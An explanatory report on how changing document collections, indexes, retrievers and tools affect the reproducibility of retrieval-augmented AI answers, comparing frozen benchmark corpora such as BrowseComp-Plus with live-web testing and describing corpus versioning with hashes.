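# Unpinned reference corpora and the reproducibility of grounded AI behaviour

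## How an AI system's behaviour depends on sources outside the model

A grounded system is an AI system that reads outside material, such as documents, web pages or the output of software tools, before it answers. Examples include customer-service assistants that look things up in a company's help pages and chatbots that search the web. Each uses a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights learned in training. The weights stay the same until someone retrains or replaces the model, but the outside material can change every day, often because it is edited by people who don't know the system exists.

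A grounded system can begin to answer differently when the texts it reads change, even if its model stays the same. This is intended, since it lets a user get today's opening hours, for example. But it also means that the results of a test run last month may no longer apply, because the system was reading different texts then.

A grounded system's reference corpus is the body of documents it can retrieve from. A snapshot is the state of a corpus, index or tool at a specified time. Pinned sources stay at an identified snapshot, while unpinned sources can change without the system's operator doing anything. Thorough pinning requires recording many details. For *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampering with retrieved text, the researchers recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, the versions of five software libraries, the random seeds, the hardware, and a corpus of 19,597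 sentences plus ten passages of their own. The operator of an assistant that searches the live web can pin the model and the prompt, but few of the other things those researchers recorded.

### From question to answer

Suppose a resident asks a town council's assistant when the library closes on Saturday. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design for grounded systems.

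A retrieval system's documents are prepared before anyone asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how software cuts the documents into short chunks and an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. A database then stores the vectors in an index, the data structure that lets a retriever find documents quickly. The index is separate from the corpus and can lag behind it. In an experiment in *LENS* (2026), a corpus doubled in size while its index stayed the same, and two conventional retrieval systems lost most of their ability to answer from the new documents because the index did not lead to them.

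When the question arrives, the retriever selects and ranks chunks for it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) discusses a "bi-encoder" design, in which a second encoder turns the question into a vector too. The retriever multiplies this vector by each chunk's vector to get a relevance score, and passes on the few chunks with the highest scores. Some systems then reorder those few with a slower model that reads the question and chunk together.

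Next, software pastes the chosen chunks into the prompt, the text that the model receives. A template in *RAG or Learning?* (2026) has one slot for the question, one for the retrieved facts, and an instruction to use only those facts. The model then answers that the library closes at 4 pm.

A model can answer badly even when its prompt contains relevant, accurate text. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.7-Max was asked which European heads of government to invite to a working group on border security. A search returned a Wikipedia sentence that dated Viktor Orbán's last term as Hungarian prime minister from 2010 to 2026. The model answered correctly when asked only whether Orbán still held the office, but on the working-group task it made what the study classes as a reasoning error.

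An agent can retrieve several times before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, contrasts the simple pipeline with systems in which the model can start further retrievals while it works. In the agent template from *RAG or Learning?*, the model returns either a new search query or a final answer at each turn. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* lists three actions for its reasoning models: searching, opening a page, and looking for text within a page. With the ordinary settings, the model also decides whether to search. Each result affects the next query, so a change to one early page can lead the agent to different pages later. Ning and Li (2026) say in *Same Agent, Different Answers* that it is an open question whether such differences grow or fade over a long run. Their experiments cover a single retrieval followed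 by a single answer.

### What a model version fixes

Language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so one question can have several possible answers. The answer *y* to a question *x* is a draw from a probability distribution:

*y* ~ P(*y* | *x*, weights, prompt and settings, corpus, index and retriever, tools)

The vertical bar means "given". Changing any term to its right can shift the probabilities, so an answer that came up nine times in ten might then come up twice in ten. A source change is a change in the corpus, index, retriever or tools while the weights and prompt stay the same.

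| Term | In the library example | Does a dated model version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The language model | Yes |
| Prompt and settings | The council's instructions to the model, and the software that serves it | Only in part |
| Corpus | The council's web pages | No |
| Index and retriever | The search system over those pages | No |
| Tools | A calendar service, a web search | No |

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. It also says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The commitment lasts only until the ID is retired, and every ID has a retirement schedule. OpenAI shut down its model o4-mini on 23 October 2026, so nobody can now rerun an experiment on it through OpenAI's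 service.

A model's name may not show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date in its name but refers to one fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI also uses aliases. According to its *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol.

The word "cached" can be similarly misleading for web sources. AWS's *Web search* describes a service that by default reads a stored copy of web content inside Amazon's systems. OpenAI searches the live internet by default and offers a cached mode as an alternative. Using a stored copy keeps the live web out of a request, but whoever holds the copy can still refresh it. The optional settings in OpenAI's *Web search* page for agents cover the amount of text, the permitted websites and the user's location, but none selects a date. The source remains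 unpinned unless the operator can name the snapshot and keep it.

### Four causes of a changed answer

A month later the resident asks again, and the assistant replies that the library closes at 1 pm. The model version is the same.

An assistant may give a new answer about a library's Saturday hours because the library has cut them and the council has corrected its web page. In that case, both the old and new answers were right when given. An editor's mistake could change the answer in the same way, because the assistant has only the page to rely on.

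A change to the index or ranking can stop the library's opening hours page from reaching the model, even if the page itself hasn't changed. For example, the council may have published a batch of pages about summer events, and one that mentions a Saturday party at the library ending at 1 pm may now outrank the opening hours page.

Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured this kind of displacement. They indexed about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents without rebuilding the index, and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original results stayed in the top 50 for each of three kinds of index. For one of the three, they report that the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the query. The new documents displaced some of the original results but did not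 change the relative order of those that remained. Replacing the encoder changes the results far more. When the same team compared three encoders on one collection, the documents retrieved by any two of them overlapped by only 43% to 54%.

These figures concern lists of documents, and a list can lose ten entries but keep the one that holds the answer. Ning and Li examined the effect on the answers themselves. They enlarged a collection of web pages from one part to seven while keeping the requested model, the prompt, the retrieval method and the number of retrieved documents fixed. When asked about a ship, the system answered "The Devastator" both times with the smaller collection and "The Executor", a different ship, both times with the larger one. Enlarging the collection also corrected answers. When asked who plays a character in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system answered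 "unknown" twice before the enlargement and gave the correct answer twice after it.

An assistant's behaviour can also change when a tool it uses changes. The calendar service that supplies its hours, for example, may have begun to report times in another time zone or to return only the first entry for each day. Such changes can be easy to miss in a tool's documentation. OpenAI's current search tool has a setting that restricts it to stored pages, but the older preview version ignores that setting and uses the live web, so two nearly identical requests can draw on different material.

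**Chance in generation.** Answers may differ even when nothing has changed, because the model chooses tokens partly at random. If the retrieved text gives 4 pm for the main library and 1 pm for a branch, the model may give either time. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so in theory the answer is fixed.

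In practice the output still varies, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model picks, and the text diverges from there. A blog post, *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, reports that when Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to one large model, it got 80 different outputs, all alike for the first 102 tokens.

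The four causes look the same to the resident. A single changed answer is weak evidence of a source change until the tester knows the system's noise floor, which is how often its answer changes when someone repeats the question under the same conditions.

### The 2020 index swap

The experiment that first showed the effect of a source change on a RAG system comes from the paper that introduced the name. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a retriever to a generator and trained the two together. Given a question *x*, the retriever assigns a probability to each passage *z*, and the generator assigns a probability to each answer *y* given the question and that passage. In one of the paper's two versions, the system adds up the products over the highest-ranking passages:

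p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The corpus enters through the passages *z*. Another encyclopedia supplies other passages, with other probabilities, and the sum comes out differently although both components are unchanged. (Many present-day systems put all the passages into one prompt instead of summing over them, but the dependence is the same.)

To demonstrate this, the team built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and compared it with their main index, from December 2018. They listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between the two dates and asked questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

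| Index | Answers naming the 2016 leader | Answers naming the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The questions are worded the same for both years, so each row scores one set of answers against two answer keys. The system mostly named leaders from the period of whichever encyclopedia it used. Chance could have had little effect, because the system searched for its highest-scoring answer rather than sampling one at random. The higher of the two mismatched figures, 12%, may arise because a 2018 encyclopedia still contains plenty of information about people who held office in 2016. The team chose these questions because the correct answers had changed, so the percentages show how strongly a source can influence an answer, not how often changing the source would change the answers to ordinary questions.

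Lewis and colleagues presented the result as an advantage because they could update the system "by simply replacing its non-parametric memory" (its index), without retraining. According to the same table, a tester who measured 70% in 2016 and repeated the test two years later, with the same questions, marking key and model weights but a fresh index, would have measured 12%.

### Three aims

What that tester has lost depends on the test's purpose. Even in the established sciences, the vocabulary of reproducibility is "nonstandard and unsettled" (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016, *What does research reproducibility mean?*). For grounded systems, it helps to distinguish three aims.

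Repeating a result exactly is the most demanding technically. It requires pinning the value of every term in the formula and controlling for chance. A developer looking for a fault needs this, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change fixed the fault or the fault just didn't appear by chance.

Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), a commentary on the Goodman paper, explains that scientists can draw the same conclusion from different studies and different data. By that standard, if a tester compares two assistants again using this month's web pages and the same one still makes fewer errors, the tester has reproduced the finding, even if none of the answers match. Repeating a test exactly on frozen pages can reproduce a mistake in the original.

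If the resident arrives at 3 pm, finds the doors shut and complains, the council has to establish what the assistant read when it answered in order to explain the output. Running the assistant again will not show this if the page has since changed, but a good record will, even after the provider has retired the model. Hagen and colleagues list compliance audit trails among the reasons to keep histories of what users asked and what the system returned, and they put the danger to users' privacy first among the risks.

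Views about unpinned sources differ mainly in which of four aims they put first. The first is to freeze the sources during testing, so that any difference between two results comes from the systems being compared. The second is to test on live sources, because those are what users get. The third is to let the sources change but record what the system read, so that others can examine an answer later. The fourth, for which Ning and Li supply a procedure, is to treat every source change as a new release and test it as one would test a new model.

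## The case for freezing the sources

Suppose a research agent answers 50% of a set of questions correctly in March, and a rival answers 56% of them in May. Both search the live web. The rival may have a better model or a search service that ranks pages better, or somebody may have published a page in April that answers several of the questions. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

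Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* for freezing the sources used to test deep-research agents, which answer a hard question by searching many times and reasoning over what they find. Researchers often test these agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that comes with answers but no documents, so each agent needs its own search service. Commercial search services are black boxes whose contents change all the time. A BrowseComp score therefore describes a complete system at one moment, and a reader can't tell how much of it is due to the retriever and how much to the model. Live searches also cost money, so fewer people can afford to repeat a test.

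Questions about live websites can also expire. Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) generated 1,000 candidate tasks about the preprint site arXiv for the WebArxiv benchmark and discarded 167 because they had expired, including 62 of the 200 that involved finding papers. They kept 510 tasks and packaged each with saved pages and screenshots, so that every agent is tested on the same version of the site.

### Building a corpus around the questions

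To turn BrowseComp into a test with fixed sources, Chen and colleagues had to find documents that supported each answer. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked for a table with three columns: a clue from the question, the address of a page that supported it, and the supporting text. The model gave no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the team's software could not fetch at least one page for another 137, which left 1,005 questions.

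Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. For each clue, they marked the words in the document that supported it, and they judged whether the documents together allowed a person to answer the whole question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed. When the students checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

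The students also labelled the documents that contain the final answer, which the team calls gold documents. A gold document need not contain the answer's exact words. If a question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is 7, that person's publication list is a gold document even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it.

A corpus of only helpful documents would be too easy to search, so the team added hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant but don't help. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team collected up to 100 Google results for each query. After the team removed duplicates, the corpus held 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 negatives.

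### Swapping the retriever under a fixed model

Because the corpus was fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the retriever while keeping the model and prompt the same. They compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural encoder that matches meanings. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
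|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

These models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, but the differences between the columns still show how much a retriever can affect scores. Each model in the table gained about 10 to 21 points from the change.

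In the same figures, gpt-oss-120B beats GPT-4.1 when both use the same retriever, whether BM25 or neural. But gpt-oss-120B scores 28.7% with BM25, while GPT-4.1 scores 35.4% with the neural retriever, so a tester who let each agent use its own search service could have published the wrong order. Some pairs have no single right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 with BM25 and loses to it with the neural retriever.

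Chen and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which they gave the model all the supporting documents instead of making it search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its earlier failures came from not finding the evidence. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached 83.3%, against 10.4% when it had to search with the neural retriever and made fewer than one search per question. Its main weakness was therefore in using the search tool, since it was much closer to GPT-4.1 at reading the evidence. A live-web test can't separate these two abilities unless somebody has already identified and saved the evidence.

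Later researchers can also add results to an unchanged corpus. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports 64.7% for a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the original documents with the same neural retriever. GPT-5 scored 70.1%, although differences in the software around the two models could account for some of the gap. On two versions of the corpus with translated documents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.8% and 42.3%. Since the versions differ in language, the experimenters could attribute the drop to a language mismatch between the questions and the documents.

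### Whether a small corpus gives a fair result

A corpus built this way is biased. Chen and colleagues dropped every question for which they could not assemble the evidence, so an agent is never tested on a question that the corpus can't answer. Shin (2026), in *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, describes the same problem in company tests, where teams often write their questions from documents already in the system. Among the teams Shin had worked with or advised, the overlap was often 100%. The systems score well in these tests, but then give confident wrong answers when users ask about things the documents don't cover.

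Shin's remedy is to remove about 20% of the source documents, write questions that those documents would answer, and check whether the system responds that it can't answer. This also requires control over the corpus, because a tester can't remove a page from the live web.

Critics can also object that a corpus of 100,000 documents lacks many pages that an agent would have found on the web. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding a large public collection of educational web pages, bringing the total to 9.77 million documents. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The neural retriever stayed ahead, and the team concluded that the small corpus was adequate for comparing retrievers and agents. However, the neural retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and the team tried only two models, both weak at this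 task.

*CORE* (2026) introduces a new search method and compares it with an existing one, OpenResearcher. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the new method's lead grew with the size of the corpus, from 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus to 8.6 on a larger corpus and 12.3 on one of 553 million documents. In both studies the better method stayed ahead, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the corpus. A small corpus may therefore be enough to tell which of two methods is better, but judging whether the improvement is worth its price requires a corpus closer in size to the one the system will search.

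Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, compared frozen pages with the live web directly. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which asks for a report based on a user's own files and a separate fixed collection of web pages. They sorted the pages into supportive ones, distractors that are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and noise, which came from searches on related themes that they designed to turn up irrelevant or misleading pages. On a set of English tasks, they ran two models first on the frozen pages and then with live search:

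| Measure | Qwen3-235B, frozen | Qwen3-235B, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro, frozen | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Required sources cited | 36.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Instructions followed | 73.6 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.1 |

The overall scores barely moved, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the frozen pages can reliably substitute for web search. They describe the citation measure as especially consistent. That holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Qwen3-235B's citation score fell by 8.3 points, the largest change on any of its measures, and gains on other measures offset the fall in the average. With only two models, the result is stronger support for using frozen pages to compare overall scores than to diagnose a particular weakness.

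Fixed collections also let the team vary the amount of irrelevant material. They made versions of each collection from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, all with the same supportive pages. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score fell from 70.7 at 64,000 tokens to 65.6 at 512,000. Since the evidence was the same, the additional distractors and noise probably caused the decline.

### A dated encyclopedia

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a whole encyclopedia as its fixed corpus. Agents write research reports, and the benchmark measures how much of the relevant knowledge the reports cover. It has 144 research requests and 44,102 scoring points, each based on a link between two Wikipedia articles. The team ran seven models in the same research program, which could search and open pages only in one copy of English Wikipedia, labelled enwiki-20260701-v1. Scores ranged from 32.0% for Gemma 4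 31B to 47.9% for Qwen3.8 Max. Huang and colleagues could attribute the differences to the models because all seven had the same sources, workflow and search limits.

Nine of the evaluated agents, including the top scorer, Claude Opus 5 (57.0%), used their own web search in July and August 2026. Nobody can now rerun them on the sources they had then.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% with the frozen encyclopedia and 36.5% with its own web search. The scoring points come from Wikipedia, and the common program searched only Wikipedia, planned the research and checked for gaps. The restricted search and the added steps may both have helped. By contrast, on 24 of the requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.4% in the common program and 57.1% in a different one that searched the live web. The live program made about 134 successful searches per request and the common one about 10. Both comparisons changed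 several things at once, so neither isolates the effect of freezing.

Within the frozen group, the team could assess searching separately from writing. They scored the material each model retrieved for a separate sample of 24 requests, and then scored its reports. One of the scores was breadth, which measures how many major aspects of the topic are covered. The material Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved scored 52.9% for breadth, but its reports scored only 33.8%. Qwen3.8 Max retrieved slightly less breadth, at 49.4%, but lost much less of it in its reports, which scored 44.4%. Someone trying to improve Qwen3.7 Plus should therefore look first at how it writes up what it finds.

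### Training on frozen sources

Training an agent on the same frozen pages may make it perform worse than training it on the live web. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with about 7 billion weights on ten benchmarks. Three agents trained on static or simulated web data averaged 18.8%, 40.8% and 50.9%. Three that other teams had trained on the live web averaged 56.6%, 57.6% and 66.8%, and Wan and colleagues' own best agent, also trained on the live web, reached 71.1%. They conclude that live search during training substantially improves performance.

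However, the teams behind these agents used different questions, training methods and amounts of training. The three agents trained on static or simulated data differ by as much as 32 points, and the best of them, Search-R1, is less than 6 points behind the weakest agent trained on the live web. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark, Search-R1 scored 11.1%, while DeepResearcher, which was trained on the live web, scored 10.2%. A controlled experiment would train the same model twice with the same questions and method, once on each kind of source. Even if live training proves better, a developer can train on the live web and test on a snapshot.

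### Giving a corpus a version

A benchmark's name does not always identify its corpus. *RIVO* (2026) describes a version of the BrowseComp-Plus corpus enlarged by 30,206 documents to 130,401. A reader comparing two BrowseComp-Plus scores has to check which corpus each team searched.

The simplest solution is a dated dump, a complete copy of a collection that its publisher releases with a date in its name. Wikimedia publishes dumps of Wikipedia. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used them to build a benchmark on outdated information, with 96,124 questions about facts that changed between June and November 2024. It compared successive monthly dumps sentence by sentence to find the changes, then used a language model to write the questions. If a tester reports only that a system searched "Wikipedia" in 2024, readers can't be sure which version of any of these facts the system had access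 to.

Dataset hosting sites let testers specify a version more precisely. On Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, each saved revision has its own identifier, which a tester can use to download exactly that revision. A tester who gives only the name of the main branch gets whatever its owner saved most recently. A dated model version and an alias differ in the same way.

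A company's own documents usually have no published dump, so the operator has to make a record of them. Shin recommends a manifest that lists every document with its hash and upload time. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and even a small edit almost certainly changes it. The operator can then calculate a single hash for the whole corpus from the document hashes.

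A simplified hash shows how this works. Let each digit count as itself and each letter count as a number from a = 10 to z = 35. Start with the first character's value. For each further character, multiply the total by 37, add the character's value, and keep only the last four digits. For the text "4pm":

4 × 37 + 25 = 173

173 × 37 + 22 = 6423

The town council's corpus might consist of three very short files. The same rule combines their hashes, in alphabetical order of file name, into a corpus hash. In June that gives 8749 × 37 + 7290 = 331003, which shortens to 1003, and then 1003 × 37 + 6423 = 43534, which shortens to 3534. In July someone changes the closing time.

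| File | Text in June | Hash in June | Text in July | Hash in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| events | quiz | 8749 | quiz | 8749 |
| fees | free | 7290 | free | 7290 |
| hours | 4pm | 6423 | 1pm | 2316 |
| **Whole corpus** | | **3534** | | **9427** |

If the council had written 3534 next to its June test score, a tester in July would have seen that the corpus had changed, and could have found the edited file by comparing the two manifests. This simplified version has only 10,000 possible codes, so it would soon give two different files the same code. Real systems use a much stronger function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code.

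A hash can't show whether a change matters, because an extra space at the end of a file changes the hash just as a new closing time does. No one can recover the old text from the hash, so the operator has to keep that text as well. Shin mentions two storage systems that do this. lakeFS lets a team save numbered states of a data collection, much as programmers save versions of their code, and Deep Lake lets a user look up data as it was at an earlier time.

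Scientists who cite changing databases have faced the same problem for longer. In 2015 a working group of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, recommended that database operators time-stamp every addition, change and deletion and keep the earlier values. When a researcher cites a selection of data, the operator stores the query that produced it, the time it ran and a checksum of the result (a code like the ones above), and gives the stored query a permanent identifier. A reader can later run the query on the data as they stood then and use the checksum to confirm the result is the same. This avoids keeping a separate copy of the data for every citation.

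Software for testing grounded systems has mostly not adopted such practices. Shin reviewed seven evaluation tools in February 2026 and found none that could show which documents were in the system when a test ran. The tools keep versions of prompts, model settings and test questions. Storage systems such as lakeFS keep versions of documents, but teams have to write their own software to link a stored version to a test score. Shin suggests that the tools add a field for a corpus hash and warn users who compare scores from corpora with different hashes. The review is one engineer's reading of public documentation, and some of the tools may have changed since.

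### Why pinning the documents is not enough

If the council in the example replaced its encoder, the corpus hash would stay at 3534, but the assistant might find different pages. Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that their three encoders shared only about half of their retrieved documents. The encoders also ranked the documents they shared differently, with agreement between two encoders of only 0.32 to 0.38 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

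The effect of changing the encoder depends on the model that uses the results. Xie and colleagues tested two encoders on the same frozen pages. Switching from one to the other lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage of the required sources from 49.5% to 37.2%, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 36.2% to 35.6%.

Numerical precision is a smaller concern. To save memory, an operator can store each number in a vector with 16 bits instead of 32. Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that this moved the vectors by a distance of about 0.0006 with one 16-bit format and about 0.006 with another. They didn't test whether these shifts change which documents a retriever finds.

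Chunking can decide whether a question is answerable. Shin gives the example of a question that needs both the third and fourth paragraphs of a document. A chunk of 1,024 tokens may hold both, while chunks of 256 tokens may separate them, even though the document's hash is the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues measured a related effect. In most of their tests, the model received only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions this cutoff removed the answer from every gold document. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same corpus and retriever.

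The index can also affect what the retriever finds. An exact search compares the question with every vector. To save time, most large systems use approximate search, which checks only the vectors that seem most promising and can miss some good matches. Building an approximate index often involves random choices, so engineers have suspected that it makes results unrepeatable.

Wang, Tallent and colleagues tested whether approximate search is repeatable by building each of six index configurations five times from the same vectors, with the same random seed (the number that determines the random choices). All five builds of each configuration returned the same documents in the same order, even when they spread the collection over four machines. Approximate search is therefore repeatable if the operator fixes the seed and the settings. The experiment doesn't show that different kinds of index,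 or different seeds, give the same results, so a tester needs to record the kind of index and the seed.

Adding documents to an existing index, as Wang, Tallent and colleagues did, may also produce a different structure from rebuilding the index with the same documents. Shin therefore proposes a fingerprint of the whole test environment, combining the corpus contents, encoder version, chunking settings and retrieval configuration. For approximate search, the fingerprint should also include the index type, seed and search software version.

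### Outdated and forbidden copies

A pinned corpus goes out of date. This does no harm in a test if the answer key has the same date as the corpus, since a system that reads a 2016 encyclopedia should name the leaders of 2016. An outdated corpus is a problem for a public service, because its users want to know what is true today.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how outdated text affects answers. They gave three models a passage with the current answer and either an irrelevant passage or one with an outdated answer. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

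| Model | Correct, with irrelevant passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with irrelevant passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 21.7% |

In the remaining cases the model said it didn't know. The models are from 2024, and current ones may handle dates better. The experiment also mixes old and new text, so it doesn't show what happens when every page in a corpus is old. It applies most directly to an operator who keeps earlier versions of documents, as good versioning requires, and leaves them where the public system can find them.

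Ranking newer documents higher solves only part of this problem. When Ouyang and colleagues did so, the share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Keeping old versions in a separate archive and limiting each search to documents from one date is safer. The operator can then test on a frozen snapshot while the public service uses current pages.

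The law may prevent an operator from keeping the archive complete. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. The regulation makes an exception for scientific research if erasure would seriously impair it, but a company's archive of old test data may not qualify. Copyright can also be an obstacle, since permission to search a publisher's pages does not necessarily include permission to keep full copies or share them with other testers.

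An operator who has to delete a document can often keep its entry in the manifest, with a note of when and why the text was removed. Later testers will know the snapshot is incomplete and can leave out questions that depended on the missing document. If they legally obtain the document elsewhere, they can use the hash in the entry to check that the text is the same. Where the file name or hash could itself identify someone, the operator may have to delete the entry too.

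## The case for testing on live sources

A frozen corpus makes two systems comparable, but nobody outside the test uses it. A score from a June snapshot shows how the council's assistant would have worked in June, not how it works for residents now. The difference is larger on the open web, because saved pages leave out much of what makes a live search hard, such as expired links, sites that block automated visitors, and information that appears only after a visitor fills in a form.

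*Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of 130 search tasks on the live web. It identifies 57 tasks that depend explicitly on the current date or on facts that change often, such as product prices. Most of the ten systems tested between April and June 2025 did worse on these tasks than on the others. Human participants and OpenAI's Operator, which clicks through websites as a person does, did about as well or better on them. All ten systems are now old, but a test on saved pages would probably have hidden this difference, because a saved page shows a hotel's free rooms even to a system that can't operate the booking site.

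Fixed sources also restrict what a tester can ask. Each BrowseComp question has one short answer that never changes, which makes marking easy. *Mind2Web 2* argues that such tests differ systematically from what people ask search systems to do.

### Answering from memory

A model may also know the answer to an old question before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions without any tools, and counted a question as answered if at least one of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions this way and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With search, their scores were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but search had added only 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's.

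A correct answer without tools doesn't prove that a model saw the question in training. The model may have worked the answer out from general knowledge, or guessed it by luck given four attempts. In any of these cases, the question is a poor test of search.

To examine what the models use search for, the team then deleted from BrowseComp-Plus's frozen corpus every document that supported an answer, but left the search tool working. On average the models answered 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

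*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models search mainly to confirm their own guesses and drop correct guesses when they find no support. Their search records fit this explanation. More than half of the queries were based on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

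The prompts may explain part of the fall, however. Without tools, the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain. With the usual search prompt, they were told to cross-check their sources and answer once they had enough information. Declining to answer when the corpus lacks the evidence is also what Shin's test, which removes a fifth of the documents, is meant to reward.

### Questions about recent events

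To remedy this, the researchers wrote questions that no model could answer from memory. Each of LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the team built the benchmark. They drew candidate facts from six databases that cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.

Recent facts can still reach a model quickly if they are famous, so the team kept only obscure ones. They kept about 1,000 of about 459,000 news articles. They also dropped facts that would keep changing, such as a film's total earnings. Annotators then wrote questions that take several steps to solve. One question describes a film made by two companies, the first named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

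The team removed a question if any of three other annotators solved it within 30 minutes. Checkers also searched for older pages that would serve as well as the recent ones, and the team removed the question if they found such pages for every recent clue.

Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. The table shows results with live search for six of the eleven models, averaged over four attempts.

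| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |

There is good evidence that the new questions are about as hard for people as the BrowseComp ones. Another group of people tried both sets using web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. But the models all used one search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than old ones. The loss of memory probably explains much of the fall, though not necessarily all of it.

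The models' rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the eleven on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on live search. However, with only eleven models, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance, and 0.74 is still fairly strong. BrowseComp predicts the order of the models better than it predicts how well any of them would find something new.

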